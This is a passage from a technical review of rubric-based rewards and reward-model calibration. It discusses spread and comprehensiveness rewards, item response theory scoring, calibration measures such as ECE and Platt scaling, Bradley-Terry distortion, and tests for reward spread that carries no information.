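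Scores can also bunch near the maximum. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that coarse criteria give plausible and excellent responses the same high marks, so a strong policy gets no further reward for improving.

A criterion that every response passes can still be necessary. *RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) treats such a criterion as a reason to look more closely, not as a defect in itself. If a user asks for changes to one sheet of a workbook, the rubric should require the other sheets to stay unchanged, even if every attempt so far has left them alone.

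### A reward for spread

Chen and colleagues train a language model to write rubrics. It writes eight for each prompt, and a second, fixed model writes one response to follow each rubric. The fixed model then judges every response against every rubric. The spread reward for rubric j is

dⱼ = standard deviation, over responses i, of (sᵢⱼ − Nⱼ) / Aⱼ

where sᵢⱼ is the total that rubric j gives response i, Nⱼ is the lowest possible total, and Aⱼ is the distance between the lowest and highest possible totals. Each criterion also earns a reward for the standard deviation of its own verdicts. That reward peaks at 0.5, when half of the responses pass. Tossing a coin for each of eight responses would earn 0.46 on average, so the reward barely distinguishes a sound criterion from a random one.

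The main restraint is a reward for comprehensiveness,

(1/m) Σⱼ sᵢⱼ / Pⱼ

where m is the number of valid rubrics and Pⱼ is the most points that rubric j can award. This rewards rubric i if the response written to follow it also scores well on the other rubrics. A narrow rubric tends to produce a narrow response, which the others mark down. Comprehensiveness can contribute up to 1, whereas each spread reward has a weight of 0.1 and so contributes at most 0.05.

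A penalty for redundancy, also weighted 0.1, applies to criteria whose verdicts match on every response. Without it, a rubric could increase its spread reward by repeating a criterion. Sixteen equally weighted criteria that each pass half of the responses, independently of one another, give totals with a standard deviation of about 0.125, while sixteen copies of one such criterion give 0.5. But the penalty compares verdicts rather than wording, so it also treats two unrelated requirements as redundant if every response meets both. This further discourages criteria that every response passes.

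Chen and colleagues tested the rubrics on 700 prompts with expert-written rubrics and eight responses each. The table shows how closely rankings from an 8-billion-parameter model's rubrics matched those from the expert rubrics. A pair of responses counts as a match only if both rubrics rank the same response higher or both give a tie, so separating two responses that the expert rubric ties counts as an error.

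| Training | Rank correlation | Top response matches | Pairs match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 0.324 | 27.4% | 55.7% |
| Comprehensiveness only | 0.438 | 37.3% | 60.2% |
| + spread of totals | 0.444 | 34.8% | 60.6% |
| + spread of each criterion | 0.443 | 34.4% | 60.4% |
| + redundancy penalty (full method) | 0.452 | 37.6% | 60.9% |
| Full method, weight on spread of totals raised to 0.3 | 0.417 | 33.7% | 59.6% |
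| Full method, weight on spread of each criterion raised to 0.5 | 0.409 | 31.9% | 58.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from comprehensiveness. The two spread rewards together raised the rank correlation by only 0.005 and made the top response match less often. Increasing the weight of either spread reward produced worse rubrics than using neither.

This ablation compares the added spread with expert criteria, but not with people's choices between responses. The same judge also applied both sets of rubrics, so if it misread a response, the mistake could affect both rankings and go unnoticed.

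### Stricter criteria for strong answers

Li and colleagues try to spread out the scores of the best responses. For each of about 110,000 prompts, several language models draft criteria, which are then merged into one rubric. Next, the researchers give a model two high-scoring responses and ask what would make a response exceptional rather than merely excellent. For example, a check that code is correct might become a check that it handles edge cases within a certain running time.

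The finished rubrics average more than 30 criteria per prompt in writing and medicine. Even Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, earns about 60% of the points on average. That leaves room for improvement, but low scores don't show that the stricter criteria are right, because criteria that demand irrelevant details would lower scores too. If the two selected responses are equally good, a criterion that separates them makes an arbitrary distinction.

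Results from Chen and colleagues suggest that these fine distinctions are hard to get right. When they kept only the three responses per prompt that the expert rubric ranked highest, their 8-billion-parameter model's rank correlation with the experts fell from 0.452 to 0.209. Some of this fall is unavoidable, because any ranking is less reliable over a narrower range of quality.

RubricHub's training results are more encouraging. Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on medical questions from an earlier dataset, once with the original rubrics and once with rubrics from their own method. On HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the model scored 47.7 with the original rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. The new rubrics evidently improved the policy, but because the comparison tests the whole method, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from stricter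 criteria and how much from broader coverage, or whether the added distinctions between responses were correct.

### Discrimination as evidence of quality

Yazdani and colleagues replace the sum of points with a model from educational testing called item response theory. Each response has an unknown quality z, and each criterion has a difficulty b and a discrimination a. The probability that a response passes is

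Φ( a(z − b) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A high a means that the chance of passing rises steeply with quality. A criterion decided by coin toss has a discrimination of zero, however widely it spreads the responses, because good and bad ones pass equally often. GenRubric's spread reward does not make this distinction.

A small network estimates a and b from the text of the prompt and the criterion, and updates its estimates during training. The reward is the most probable value of z given all the verdicts and a normal prior. Passing a hard criterion raises the reward more than passing an easy one, and failing an easy criterion lowers it more than failing a hard one.

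Suppose two criteria have difficulties of 0 and 2, both have a discrimination of 1, and the prior has a variance of 1. A response that passes only the harder criterion gets a reward of 0.62, and one that passes only the easier criterion gets 0.43. If both criteria were worth the same number of points, the two responses would tie.

Whether to break such ties depends on whether the model is right. With equal discriminations, the normal curve separated 83.3% of the pairs of medical answers that had passed the same number of criteria, while a logistic curve separated none. Yet when Yazdani and colleagues fitted the full model with each curve, the two described the verdicts almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.871 and 0.863.

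A stricter test was to hide one verdict at a time and predict it from the others. The full model, a version with equal discriminations and a plain average of the other verdicts all had an AUROC of 0.658 when ranking responses to the same prompt on the hidden criterion. The full model's extra distinctions therefore did not measurably improve predictions of which response would pass.

Training results were mixed. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy, the new reward raised the average share of criteria satisfied by 1.7 percentage points compared with ordinary point totals. With two other policies, the differences were −0.2 and 0.1 points. Each result comes from one training run and reflects a judge's verdict on written criteria rather than human preference. DIVA, a rival method that weights criteria by the variance of their scores, did worse than ordinary totals with the Qwen policy, receiving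 73.1% of the available points against 73.8%.

The model also assumes that whatever the criteria have in common is quality. Yazdani and colleagues added artificial errors to the verdicts and checked how closely the training signal still matched the original. Item response rewards matched it more closely than a simple count of passes when the errors affected only some of the criteria, but less closely when the judge was more lenient towards longer responses or made random errors on every criterion.

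### Wider separation with less accurate grading

All these rubric methods rely on a judge's verdicts, so an outside check on its grades is valuable. Hasanbeig and colleagues had such a check because their spreadsheet tasks came with reference solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5 each completed the same 259 tasks. The team compared two kinds of rubric, both written by GPT-5.6 Sol and applied by the same judge.

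For the naive rubrics, the writer had only the task and the original workbook. For the RubricCraft rubrics, it also had detailed instructions and the differences between the reference solution and the original workbook. Other language-model agents then applied each rubric to an attempted solution to find missing or unfair criteria, and repaired the rubric where necessary.

The team called an output wrong if fewer than 80% of its target cells matched the reference. An output passed a rubric if its grade was at least 3.5 out of 4, and failed if its grade was below 3.

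| Measure | Naive rubrics | RubricCraft rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the highest and lowest model averages | 10.2 points | 4.9 points |
| Wrong outputs passed | 42.6% | 29.5% |
| Outputs accepted by the benchmark but failed by the rubric | 2.6% | 0% |
| Pairs with clearly different cell accuracy that the rubric tied or reversed | 53.9% | 34.1% |
| Average grade of Astra's accepted outputs minus that of its rejected ones | 12.2 points | 18.0 points |

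Grades in the first and last rows are on a scale of 0 to 100. The difference between model averages resembles sharpness, while the last row is closer to resolution because it compares grades for outputs with different outcomes. The naive rubrics spread the models twice as far apart but separated correct from incorrect work less well. Hasanbeig and colleagues conclude that separation is informative "only when it tracks correctness".

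Almost all of the wider spread came from debugging tasks, on which Astra scored 27 and 30 points above the other two models under the naive rubrics. Both kinds of rubric passed few of the badly wrong outputs on those tasks. The naive rubrics' extra passes came mainly from financial models and templates. The results therefore do not show that misgrading caused the wider spread.

RubricCraft also had an advantage in this test because its writer had seen changes from the same reference solutions that served as the answer key. The repair step made little difference. In repeated gradings of Astra's work, the rubrics passed 32.7% of wrong outputs before repair and 32.1% after, so the improvement probably came from the instructions and the reference solutions. The answer key also had errors. In an audit of 19 tasks whose rubrics had changed in a separate round of repairs, agents judged the reference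 wrong on 11.

Graded scores still distinguish between models more often than a simple pass or fail. The benchmark's own checker gave all three models the same result on 225 of the 259 tasks, while both kinds of rubric separated the best and worst models by at least 12.5 points on about 44% of tasks.

### Whether broken ties are correct

*IdeaReward* scores research ideas with a Bradley-Terry model instead of a rubric, so a score can take any value and two ideas rarely tie. The paper tests the model's rankings against outcomes in two sets of pairs, one matching accepted with rejected conference papers and the other matching papers with very different citation rates. The better version of the model ranked 67.8% of the first set and 72.4% of the second correctly, compared with 62.8% and 60.6% for the best of 23 alternatives on each set.

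These accuracies show that the scores contain information, but not that the model breaks ties correctly. The benchmark gives half credit for a tie, so breaking ties at random wouldn't change a judge's expected accuracy. If a judge ties on 40% of pairs and has an accuracy of 62.8%, it must be right on 71.3% of the pairs it separates. If IdeaReward did equally well on those pairs, its overall accuracy of 67.8% would imply that it was right on 62.5% of the tied ones. Measuring IdeaReward's accuracy on only the pairs the other judge ties would test this directly, and a result above 50% would show that the finer scores add information.

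Even that test would not show whether the model separates ideas of equal merit, because the benchmark leaves out close pairs. The accepted paper's average review score must exceed the rejected paper's by at least 0.5, and the more cited paper must have at least twice the other's citation rate. Expert disagreement could help here. Two annotators independently ranked 200 sets of ideas and chose the same best idea in 80.5% of them. If IdeaReward's scores reflect how clear a preference is, the gaps between scores should be smaller on the sets where the annotators disagreed.

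## Calibration measured in published reward models

Most papers on the methods described so far report accuracy but not calibration. The few that measure calibration compare forecasts with people's choices, a benchmark's correct answers, or the results of software tests, depending on the study. A reward model with inflated gaps can therefore look badly calibrated by one standard and almost perfectly calibrated by another.

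### Raw gaps against human choices

The most direct check compares raw reward gaps with what people chose. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones, Ndousse and colleagues, 2022) does this for Anthropic's early preference models. It plots accuracy against the size of the gap, Δ, next to the curve 1 / (1 + exp(−Δ)) that a calibrated Bradley-Terry model should follow. Models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly underconfident, meaning they were right a little more often than their gaps implied. Because the gaps were uncorrected, scale inflation would have been visible in the plot.

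The team checked calibration because they were about to use the scores as rewards. They inferred that further training should bring diminishing returns once a policy's scores are high enough. On a calibrated scale, increasing a response's lead over a fixed comparison response from 0 to 1 point raises the share of people who prefer it from 50% to 73%, but increasing the lead from 4 to 5 points raises that share only from 98.2% to 99.3%.

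### One correct answer out of four

Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured the calibration of the Bradley-Terry reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Outside the Ties subset, each prompt in that benchmark has four responses, one of them correct. The Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items, gives the probability that response i is the best of the four as

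exp(rᵢ) / ( exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + exp(r₃) + exp(r₄) )

The team pooled the four probabilities from every prompt, sorted them into ten equal-width bins, and compared each bin's average probability with the fraction of its responses that were correct. They left out the Ties prompts and two models trained with a different kind of loss.

Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate. ECE correlated most strongly with the overall leaderboard score, though not perfectly. Among categories, the correlation was strongest for Safety and for Focus, which tests whether a model detects off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction following. Thies and colleagues suggest that safety and relevance vary by degree, which confidence can reflect, whereas one small error makes a mathematical answer wrong. Category size could also explain the pattern more simply, since Safety and Focus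 are among the benchmark's larger categories and therefore influence an ECE pooled over all prompts more than the other two, which are small.

The link between ECE and accuracy is partly arithmetic. Suppose a model's reward gaps are so wide that its top-scored response gets nearly 100% and the other three get nearly 0%. If the model is right on a share a of the prompts, its pooled ECE is (1 − a)/2, which is 0.15 at 70% accuracy and 0.05 at 90%. Among models this confident, ECE would therefore give the same ranking as accuracy. The study charts ECE only for the ten best-calibrated models, too narrow a selection to show how common such extreme confidence is.

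The choice of standard has a larger effect. RewardBench 2 treats one response as correct, whatever share of people would prefer it. In the worked example with models A, B and C, model A correctly forecast that 80% of people would prefer the better response in each clear pair. If a benchmark contained only those pairs and marked the better response as correct, model A would be right every time but look underconfident by 20 percentage points. Model B, with all its gaps tripled, would be off by only 1.5 points. Selecting reward models by this kind of ECE would therefore favour inflated gaps whenever the ranking was good.

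The paper's appendix also prints the formula without the exponentials, as a ratio of raw scores. With that formula, scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 would give the first response a probability of 50% instead of 64%. Adding 10 to every score should change nothing, but it would lower the 50% to 28%. If all the scores were negative, as Skywork V1's were in the Wimbledon example, the lowest-scoring response would get the highest probability. This may be only a slip in the printed formula, since the paper notes elsewhere that models often output the logarithms of the strengths. If the calculation used the formula as printed, the results would not describe Bradley-Terry forecasts.

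Thies and colleagues also prove that forecasts can be calibrated for first place but not for pairs, or for pairs but not for first place. Suppose a third of people rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, A, C, and a third rank them C, A, B. Each answer comes first a third of the time, so a reward model that scores all three equally forecasts first place correctly. But it also forecasts an even split between A and B, although two thirds of people prefer A to B. The benchmark result therefore doesn't directly test the pairwise forecasts implied by reward gaps.

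### Calibration after a fitted correction

*WILDREWARD* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports the lowest ECE among these studies, for a reward model trained without the Bradley-Terry loss. The training data were 186,000 responses from real conversations with chatbots. A language model used each user's next message to grade the user's apparent satisfaction on four levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction. The reward model learned to predict the probability that a response exceeds each level, and its score is the expected level, between 1 and 4.

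To measure calibration, the team used the middle difficulty level of RM-Bench, a benchmark of paired responses. They turned each gap into a confidence with

confidence = σ( a × gap + b )

This correction is called Platt scaling. Its parameters, a and b, were fitted on half of the pairs, and ECE was measured on the other half. WildReward's ECE was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for ArmoRM.

Some correction was necessary because WildReward's scores are not log-odds. When Peng and colleagues kept only pairs with a gap above 0.2, about half of the data remained and accuracy was 87%, whereas the Bradley-Terry rule converts a gap of 0.2 to a probability of 55%. Overall accuracy was 77% or 78%, depending on model size, so accuracy on the other half must have been just under 70%. The model was therefore right more often on pairs with larger gaps.

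The ECE doesn't show this, however, and it can't reveal scale inflation either. If a developer tripled every gap, the fitted value of a would fall to a third, every confidence would stay the same, and so would the ECE. Models A and B from the worked example would get identical results. The other parameter, b, can keep the ECE low even when the size of the gap doesn't help predict whether the model is right. If a model were right on 78% of pairs whatever the size of the gap, the fit would set a to zero and choose b so that every pair gets a confidence of 78%, and the ECE would be close to zero.

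A nonzero b also breaks the symmetry of a pairwise forecast. If two responses have the same score, each must have a 50% chance of being preferred, but with b = 0.7 the formula gives each 67%. A logistic curve fits WildReward's gaps better than ArmoRM's, but this comparison can't show which model's raw gaps were closer to the truth.

### Comparing uncertainty estimates

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of adding an uncertainty estimate to a reward model. Two of them train several versions of part of the model and measure how much the versions' scores differ, one switches off random units, and one uses Bayesian statistics on the final layer. Each method gives a response a score and an interval around that score. The model counts as confident about a pair of responses if their intervals don't overlap.

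The framework comes close to the meteorologists' rule of maximising sharpness subject to calibration. It first rejects settings whose ECE on validation data exceeds 0.05, or whose probability bounds are off by more than 0.01. A bound counts as wrong only if the true frequency lies outside it, so a model could pass the second test with intervals too wide to be useful. The framework then ranks the remaining settings by

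CT / ( w + 0.2(1 − w) ) − CF / ( (1 − w) + 0.2w )

where w is accuracy, CT is the share of pairs on which the model is confident and right, and CF the share on which it is confident and wrong. Take a model with an accuracy of 80%. If it is confident and right on 60% of pairs and confident and wrong on 5%, it scores 0.58. If it is confident about every pair, it scores only 0.40, and if it is never confident, it scores 0.

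No method was consistently best. The starting language model mattered more than the method, and methods that train only a small part of the network did much better when that model had already been trained as a reward model. Increasing model size brought diminishing gains, which the study attributes to larger models being more overconfident.

The ranking score doesn't detect scale inflation, because tripling all the scores and intervals leaves the same pairs overlapping. Only the ECE threshold guards against it. The ranking score also doesn't reward identifying a near-tie, because the intervals overlap both when a model predicts with high confidence that people split evenly and when its prediction is very uncertain.

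### Whether miscalibration damages reinforcement learning

Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) argue in *SWE-RM* that calibration determines whether a reward model is safe to train against. Their reward models estimate the probability that a coding agent's complete attempt at a software task succeeded. The task's tests, rather than human preferences, determine whether it did.

Two of these models, A and B, were almost equally good at picking the best of several attempts, improving the success rate by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. But B's calibration error was three times as large, and its AUROC, the chance that a successful attempt outscores a failed one, was 0.095 lower. A policy trained on A's scores improved steadily, while training on B's scores became unstable and collapsed.

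This comparison shows that success at picking the best attempt doesn't guarantee success in reinforcement learning. It doesn't isolate the effect of calibration, because B also ranked attempts less accurately and learned from different data. Both were trained on 20,000 examples, but A's came from several sources and had two successes per failure, while B's came from one source and had four failures per success.

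The main training experiment has the same weakness, because SWE-RM was trained on about 100,000 examples and the poorly calibrated reward model it was compared with was trained on 5,000. On four further coding benchmarks, a policy trained on SWE-RM's scores alone solved 20.4%, 33.0%, 18.8% and 31.3% of tasks, while one trained on the poorly calibrated model solved 12.0%, 21.0%, 10.0% and 15.0%.

Another experiment varied only the ratio of successes to failures in the training data. The table gives the results on attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Max, a coding model that solves 67.0% of the test tasks in one attempt.

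| Successes to failures | Success rate in training data | AUROC | ECE | Success rate when picking the best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 67% | 0.755 | 0.121 | 71.0% |
| 1:1 | 50% | 0.734 | 0.157 | 70.2% |
| 1:2 | 33% | 0.736 | 0.371 | 69.4% |
| 1:4 | 20% | 0.742 | 0.299 | 71.8% |
| 1:8 | 11% | 0.738 | 0.541 | 70.6% |

ECE more than quadruples from the first row to the last, while AUROC hardly changes. This is probably because each model learned the success rate of its training data. If a model predicts an 11% success rate on average and 67% of attempts succeed, its predictions are 56 percentage points too low on average, close to the ECE of 0.541 in the last row. Adding a constant to all the log-odds would correct most of that error without changing the ranking, so this kind of miscalibration is weak evidence about how informative the scores are.

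Shum and colleagues also offer a theoretical argument. Let r be the score of an attempt, c its true result (1 or 0) and ∇ ln π the direction that makes the attempt more likely. Training on the scores follows the average of r · ∇ ln π, whereas ideal training would follow the average of c · ∇ ln π. They claim that the two averages are equal if the reward model is calibrated, and that miscalibration adds a bias of

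average of ( r − E[c | r] ) · ∇ ln π

where E[c | r] is the actual success rate among attempts with score r.

The formula correctly describes one source of error, but the claim that calibration removes all bias is false. Suppose a policy writes two solutions equally often, and one works while the other fails. A reward model that scores both 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but the expected update is zero, whereas rewarding the true results would make the working solution more likely. The formula omits the average of (c − E[c | r]) · ∇ ln π, where c is the true result and r is the score. This term depends on differences in the true results that the scores don't capture, so an unbiased update needs scores that are informative as well as calibrated.

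Miscalibration can also be harmless. Shum and colleagues train with GSPO, a variant of GRPO that also normalises scores within each group. If every successful attempt scores 0.9 and every failed one 0.6, the reward model is badly calibrated, but normalisation produces the same advantages as scores of 1 and 0. Miscalibration can even make updates less noisy, although the paper claims it makes them noisier. Halving all the scores of a calibrated model makes it miscalibrated but cuts the variance of the updates to a quarter.

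The AUROC and ECE in this study pool attempts at 500 different tasks, so a reward model can do well on both partly by recognising which tasks are easy. This may explain why SWE-Gym's earlier reward model had almost the same AUROC as SWE-RM on attempts by a smaller coding model (0.776 against 0.783) but was far worse at picking the best of 32 attempts at a task (a success rate of 51.2% against 62.0%). A policy trained with group normalisation also learns only from differences between attempts at the same task.

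Adding SWE-RM's score to the test result produced the best policy, with a success rate of 54.8% on the main benchmark, compared with 51.8% using test results alone. One purpose of the added score is to distinguish between attempts that both pass the tests. AUROC and ECE don't measure whether these distinctions are right, because AUROC only compares successes with failures, and ECE only compares each score with the success rate of the attempts that receive it.

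### Accurate probabilities distorted by comparisons

*Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the loss itself pulls a model away from the true probabilities, whereas in the studies so far a forecast could go wrong because of limited data or an unsuitable correction. A language world model predicts the results of an action described in text. Here, a simulated robot arm pushes a cube past a protected object, and the model assigns probabilities to 12 possible outcomes. The team computed the true probabilities by running each push under 80 combinations of friction, delay and position error.

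They first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on the true probabilities, then continued its training with comparisons. A judge looked at two possible outcomes and chose the one closer to what had actually happened. The Bradley-Terry loss treated the model's probability for each outcome as its strength:

loss = −ln( p(winner) / ( p(winner) + p(loser) ) )

A simplified case shows what goes wrong. Suppose the cube ends up on the left 60% of the time, on the right 40% of the time, and never in the middle. When the judge compares left with middle, left wins 60% of the time. Middle wins the other 40%, when the cube goes right, because middle is closer to right than left is. For the same reason, middle beats right 60% of the time. If all pairs are equally common, the Bradley-Terry strengths that best fit these results are 42.7% for left, 32.5% for middle and 24.8% for right. The model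 gives the middle almost a third of the probability even though the cube never ends up there, and more comparisons would only bring the model closer to these figures.

The table shows results from the real experiment, with 64 comparisons per condition and two runs of each method. The last column is for a loss that uses the same comparisons but accounts for the judge's rule.

| Measure | Before comparisons | After Bradley-Terry training | After training with the judge's rule |
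|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on outcomes that never occur | 0.8% | 39.0%, 43.1% | 0.5%, 0.6% |
| Entropy (true value 0.526) | 0.539 | 1.425, 1.449 | 0.517, 0.534 |
| Most likely outcome correct | 95.4% | 94.9%, 93.9% | 94.2%, 90.7% |
| ECE over outcomes | 0.002 | 0.040, 0.036 | 0.003, 0.002 |
| Pushes wrongly rejected as too dangerous | 1.7% | 12.8%, 13.2% | 1.7%, 1.5% |

Before training, Shi and colleagues calculated that the Bradley-Terry optimum would put 37.9% of its probability on outcomes that never occur. With only 16 comparisons per condition, the trained model already put 33.1% there. Part of this probability fell on physically impossible events, but about 29 percentage points remained when the team removed those events and repeated the training. The practical effect depended on how the model was used. Choosing a new danger threshold for the trained model eliminated most of the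 loss from rejected pushes, but choosing it requires the true probabilities that the comparisons were meant to replace.

The ECE looks small because it averages the error over 12 outcomes, most of them rare. The outcome the model rated most likely was still nearly always correct, so an accuracy test would also have missed the damage.

Bradley-Terry reward models can still forecast preferences well despite this finding. In the simplified case, the fitted strengths imply that left beats middle 57% of the time and beats right 63% of the time, both close to the true 60%. The large error appears only when someone reads the strengths as how often each outcome occurs. A developer similarly reinterprets a preference score by reading it as the probability that an answer is correct, as in the test on RewardBench 2. The experiment covers one small model, one simulated task and one judge, but the location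 of the optimum doesn't depend on the model.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares the calibration of the same reward model trained with and without an objective that widens its gaps. Shi and colleagues follow one model before and after training, but it isn't a reward model, and its forecasts became less sharp. WildReward and ArmoRM differ in their data, loss and base language models.

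*CHARM: Calibrating Reward Models With Chatbot Arena Scores* (2025) uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean how closely a reward model's win rates for language models match human ones. Its method corrects a Skywork reward model that overrates the responses of particular language models. It compares each language model's win rate according to the reward model with the rate implied by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two responses. On responses from 24 language models, the corrected reward model's win rates were closer to the human ones than the original's were. A win rate summarises many prompts, so a close match doesn't show that the forecast for any single pair of responses is right.

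The closest evidence comes from changing the labels instead of the loss. Training on majority labels, which widens the gaps between scores, usually worsened log loss compared with training on soft labels. The argument that margins damage calibration by widening these gaps still relies mainly on the mathematics of the loss functions. The studies that introduced margin losses could have tested it easily, since the scores they used to compute accuracy also give the size of every gap.

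## Tests for reward spread that carries no information

A developer can find out what a spread-widening change achieved by comparing the reward models from before and after it. The developer has both models score the same held-out pairs of responses, which neither model trained on, and checks the scores against people's choices. Scale inflation and arbitrary distinctions affect these data differently, and no single test detects both.

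### Reliability diagrams without arbitrary bins

The evaluator first shuffles the order within each pair, because preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. A reliability diagram then plots how often people preferred the first response against the forecast probability that they would. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. An overconfident model's curve is flatter than the diagonal, because its 90% forecasts come true less than 90% of the time and its 10% forecasts more than 10%. The diagram needs a histogram of the forecasts beside it, because the curve doesn't show sharpness. For example, a reward model that gives every response the same score has a single point, on the diagonal at 50%.

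Reward gaps can take any value, so few pairs share a forecast and the evaluator has to group them. The usual method is to divide the range into equal bins, but the result can depend heavily on the number of bins. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted 86 daily forecasts of rain at Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three drastically different diagrams. With ten bins, the curve had a sharp spike near 25% because too few forecasts fell there.

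Their alternative, CORP, derives the bins from the data. It assumes only that the observed frequency should never fall as the forecast rises, and it uses isotonic regression to find the best-fitting curve with this property. The algorithm sorts the pairs by forecast and starts with each outcome as its own group. Whenever a group has a lower frequency than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two. Suppose six pairs, sorted by forecast, have the outcomes 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are out of order, so both become ½. The fourth is lower than ½, so it joins them and all three become ⅓. The result is 0, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1.

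Each flat stretch of the curve is a bin, and its height is the frequency of the event in that bin. For the European weather centre's forecasts at Niamey, CORP put all forecasts of rain between 40% and 81% into one bin, and it rained 48% of the time in that bin. Within that range, a higher forecast did not mean that rain was more likely.

Dimitriadis and colleagues also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far the curve could deviate from it by chance. They simulate outcomes as if every forecast were correct, redraw the curve each time, and mark the range that contains 90% of the simulated curves at each point. They assume the cases are independent. Entering each pair in both orders, as *RewardUQ* does, makes the diagram symmetrical but adds no evidence, so the evaluator should count each pair only once when drawing the band. Pairs that share a prompt aren't fully independent either.

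This test detects overconfidence but doesn't identify its cause, because stretched gaps and arbitrary distinctions both flatten the curve.

### Weaknesses of the expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number, which can be zero for a useless model. *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores* gives the example of an event that has a 90% chance of happening in half of all cases and a 10% chance in the rest. A constant forecast of 50% has no calibration error, but its Brier score is 0.25, compared with 0.09 for the true probabilities.

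ECE also depends on the bins. If the responses in each pair are in random order and there is only one bin, every reward model has an ECE close to zero, because the average forecast and the observed frequency are both about 50%. With more bins, errors can still cancel inside each one. Suppose a model forecasts a 61% chance that the first response is preferred in pairs where it is preferred 69% of the time, and a 69% chance in an equal number of pairs where it is preferred 61% of the time. A bin from 60% to 70% then shows no error.

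Using many narrow bins makes ECE overstate miscalibration. Even a perfectly calibrated model has some ECE by chance, because the observed frequency in a small bin rarely matches the forecast. On 1,000 pairs with forecasts near 50%, the expected ECE is about 0.04 with ten equally filled bins and about 0.09 with fifty. A developer could therefore make a reward model look better or worse calibrated just by changing the number of bins.

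### Whether resolution rose with sharpness

Wider gaps usually raise sharpness whether or not they carry information, so the evaluator also has to measure resolution. Murphy's formula is exact only when pairs in the same group have identical forecasts, which rarely happens with reward gaps. CORP avoids the problem by comparing three average scores, using either the Brier score or the log loss. S is the score of the model's own forecasts, S_C the score after isotonic regression has recalibrated them, and S_R the score of a constant forecast at the overall frequency, which is about 50% here. Then

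miscalibration = S − S_C

discrimination = S_R − S_C

and S equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus S_R. Under the Brier score, these terms match Murphy's reliability and resolution as long as the observed frequency never falls as the forecast rises.

The rain forecasts at Niamey show why the parts of the Brier score matter more than the total. A constant forecast scores 0.244 on these data.

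| Forecast | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw ensemble from the European centre | 0.266 | 0.066 | 0.044 |
| The same ensemble after statistical correction | 0.232 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| Long-run rainfall records | 0.234 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| Statistical model of local data | 0.206 | 0.017 | 0.056 |

The raw ensemble scored worse than a constant forecast but discriminated between wet and dry days better than the long-run records did. Statistical correction removed most of its miscalibration but also about a third of its discrimination. These differences are uncertain because the data cover only 86 days. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) reports that existing calibration methods can have the same side effect in neural networks, improving calibration metrics while making the forecasts less informative. An evaluator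 who tracked only calibration would count this as an improvement.

Pohle used the decomposition to explain why American professional forecasters predict inflation and growth much less accurately for the next quarter than for the current one. Their forecasts showed no sign of miscalibration. The drop in accuracy came from a loss of resolution, which a calibration test alone would not have detected.

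If a reward model's sharpness and resolution both rise, the wider gaps carry information. If only sharpness rises, the model has just become more confident. Small samples inflate resolution for every model, because isotonic regression fits some of the noise in the outcomes, so even random scores appear to have a little resolution. The evaluator can avoid this by fitting the curve on half of the pairs and computing the measures on the other half.

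### Recalibrating with one scaling factor

The recalibration test measures how much of the damage a developer could undo. The evaluator divides the held-out pairs in two and uses one half to find the factor a that minimises the average of

−ln σ( a × gap )

where the gap is the chosen response's reward minus the rejected one's. A value of a below 1 means that the gaps were too wide. The evaluator then applies the factor to the other half and measures the loss there. The formula has no constant term, so two responses with equal scores keep a forecast of 50%.

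Some loss always remains after recalibration because people disagree, so the evaluator has to recalibrate the old model too, with its own factor, and compare the two remaining losses. If the new model's loss was higher before recalibration but not after, the change inflated the reward scale. If it is still higher, the new model has probably lost information, for example by making arbitrary distinctions.

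*Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) applies the same idea during training. It fits one scaling factor after each pass through the data and stops when the rescaled loss, rather than the raw loss, is lowest. This gave a lower final loss on several types of data and networks. A developer could use the method on a reward model to see when training stops adding information and only widens the gaps between rewards.

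A single scaling factor can't correct uneven stretching, which margin losses cause. Suppose people split 60–40 on half of the pairs and 90–10 on the rest, and training with a fixed margin of 3 produces forecasts of 91.1% and 99.4%. The best single factor is about 0.35, which turns these into 69% and 86%. The model still distinguishes the two kinds of pairs perfectly, so isotonic regression would restore 60% and 90%, even though the errors left after rescaling look like lost information. When a loss remains after rescaling, the evaluator should try isotonic regression before concluding that the distinctions are arbitrary.

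### The tests applied to models B and C

Suppose the reward model before the change is model A from the opening example, and the change produces either model B, which triples all the gaps, or model C, which scores near-ties apart at random.

| Measure | A (before) | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest forecast, and how often it comes true | 80%, 80% | 98.5%, 80% | 80%, 65% |
| Share of forecasts at 50% | half | half | none |
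| Sharpness | 0.045 | 0.117 | 0.09 |
| Resolution | 0.045 | 0.045 | 0.0225 |
| Best scaling factor | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Brier score above A's after rescaling | 0 | 0 | 0.0225 |

Both models are miscalibrated, since their curves on the reliability diagram are too flat. The histogram also shows that model C no longer makes any forecasts of 50%. This may mean that its extra spread carries no information, but those forecasts would also disappear if the model had learned real preferences on those pairs. The histogram alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

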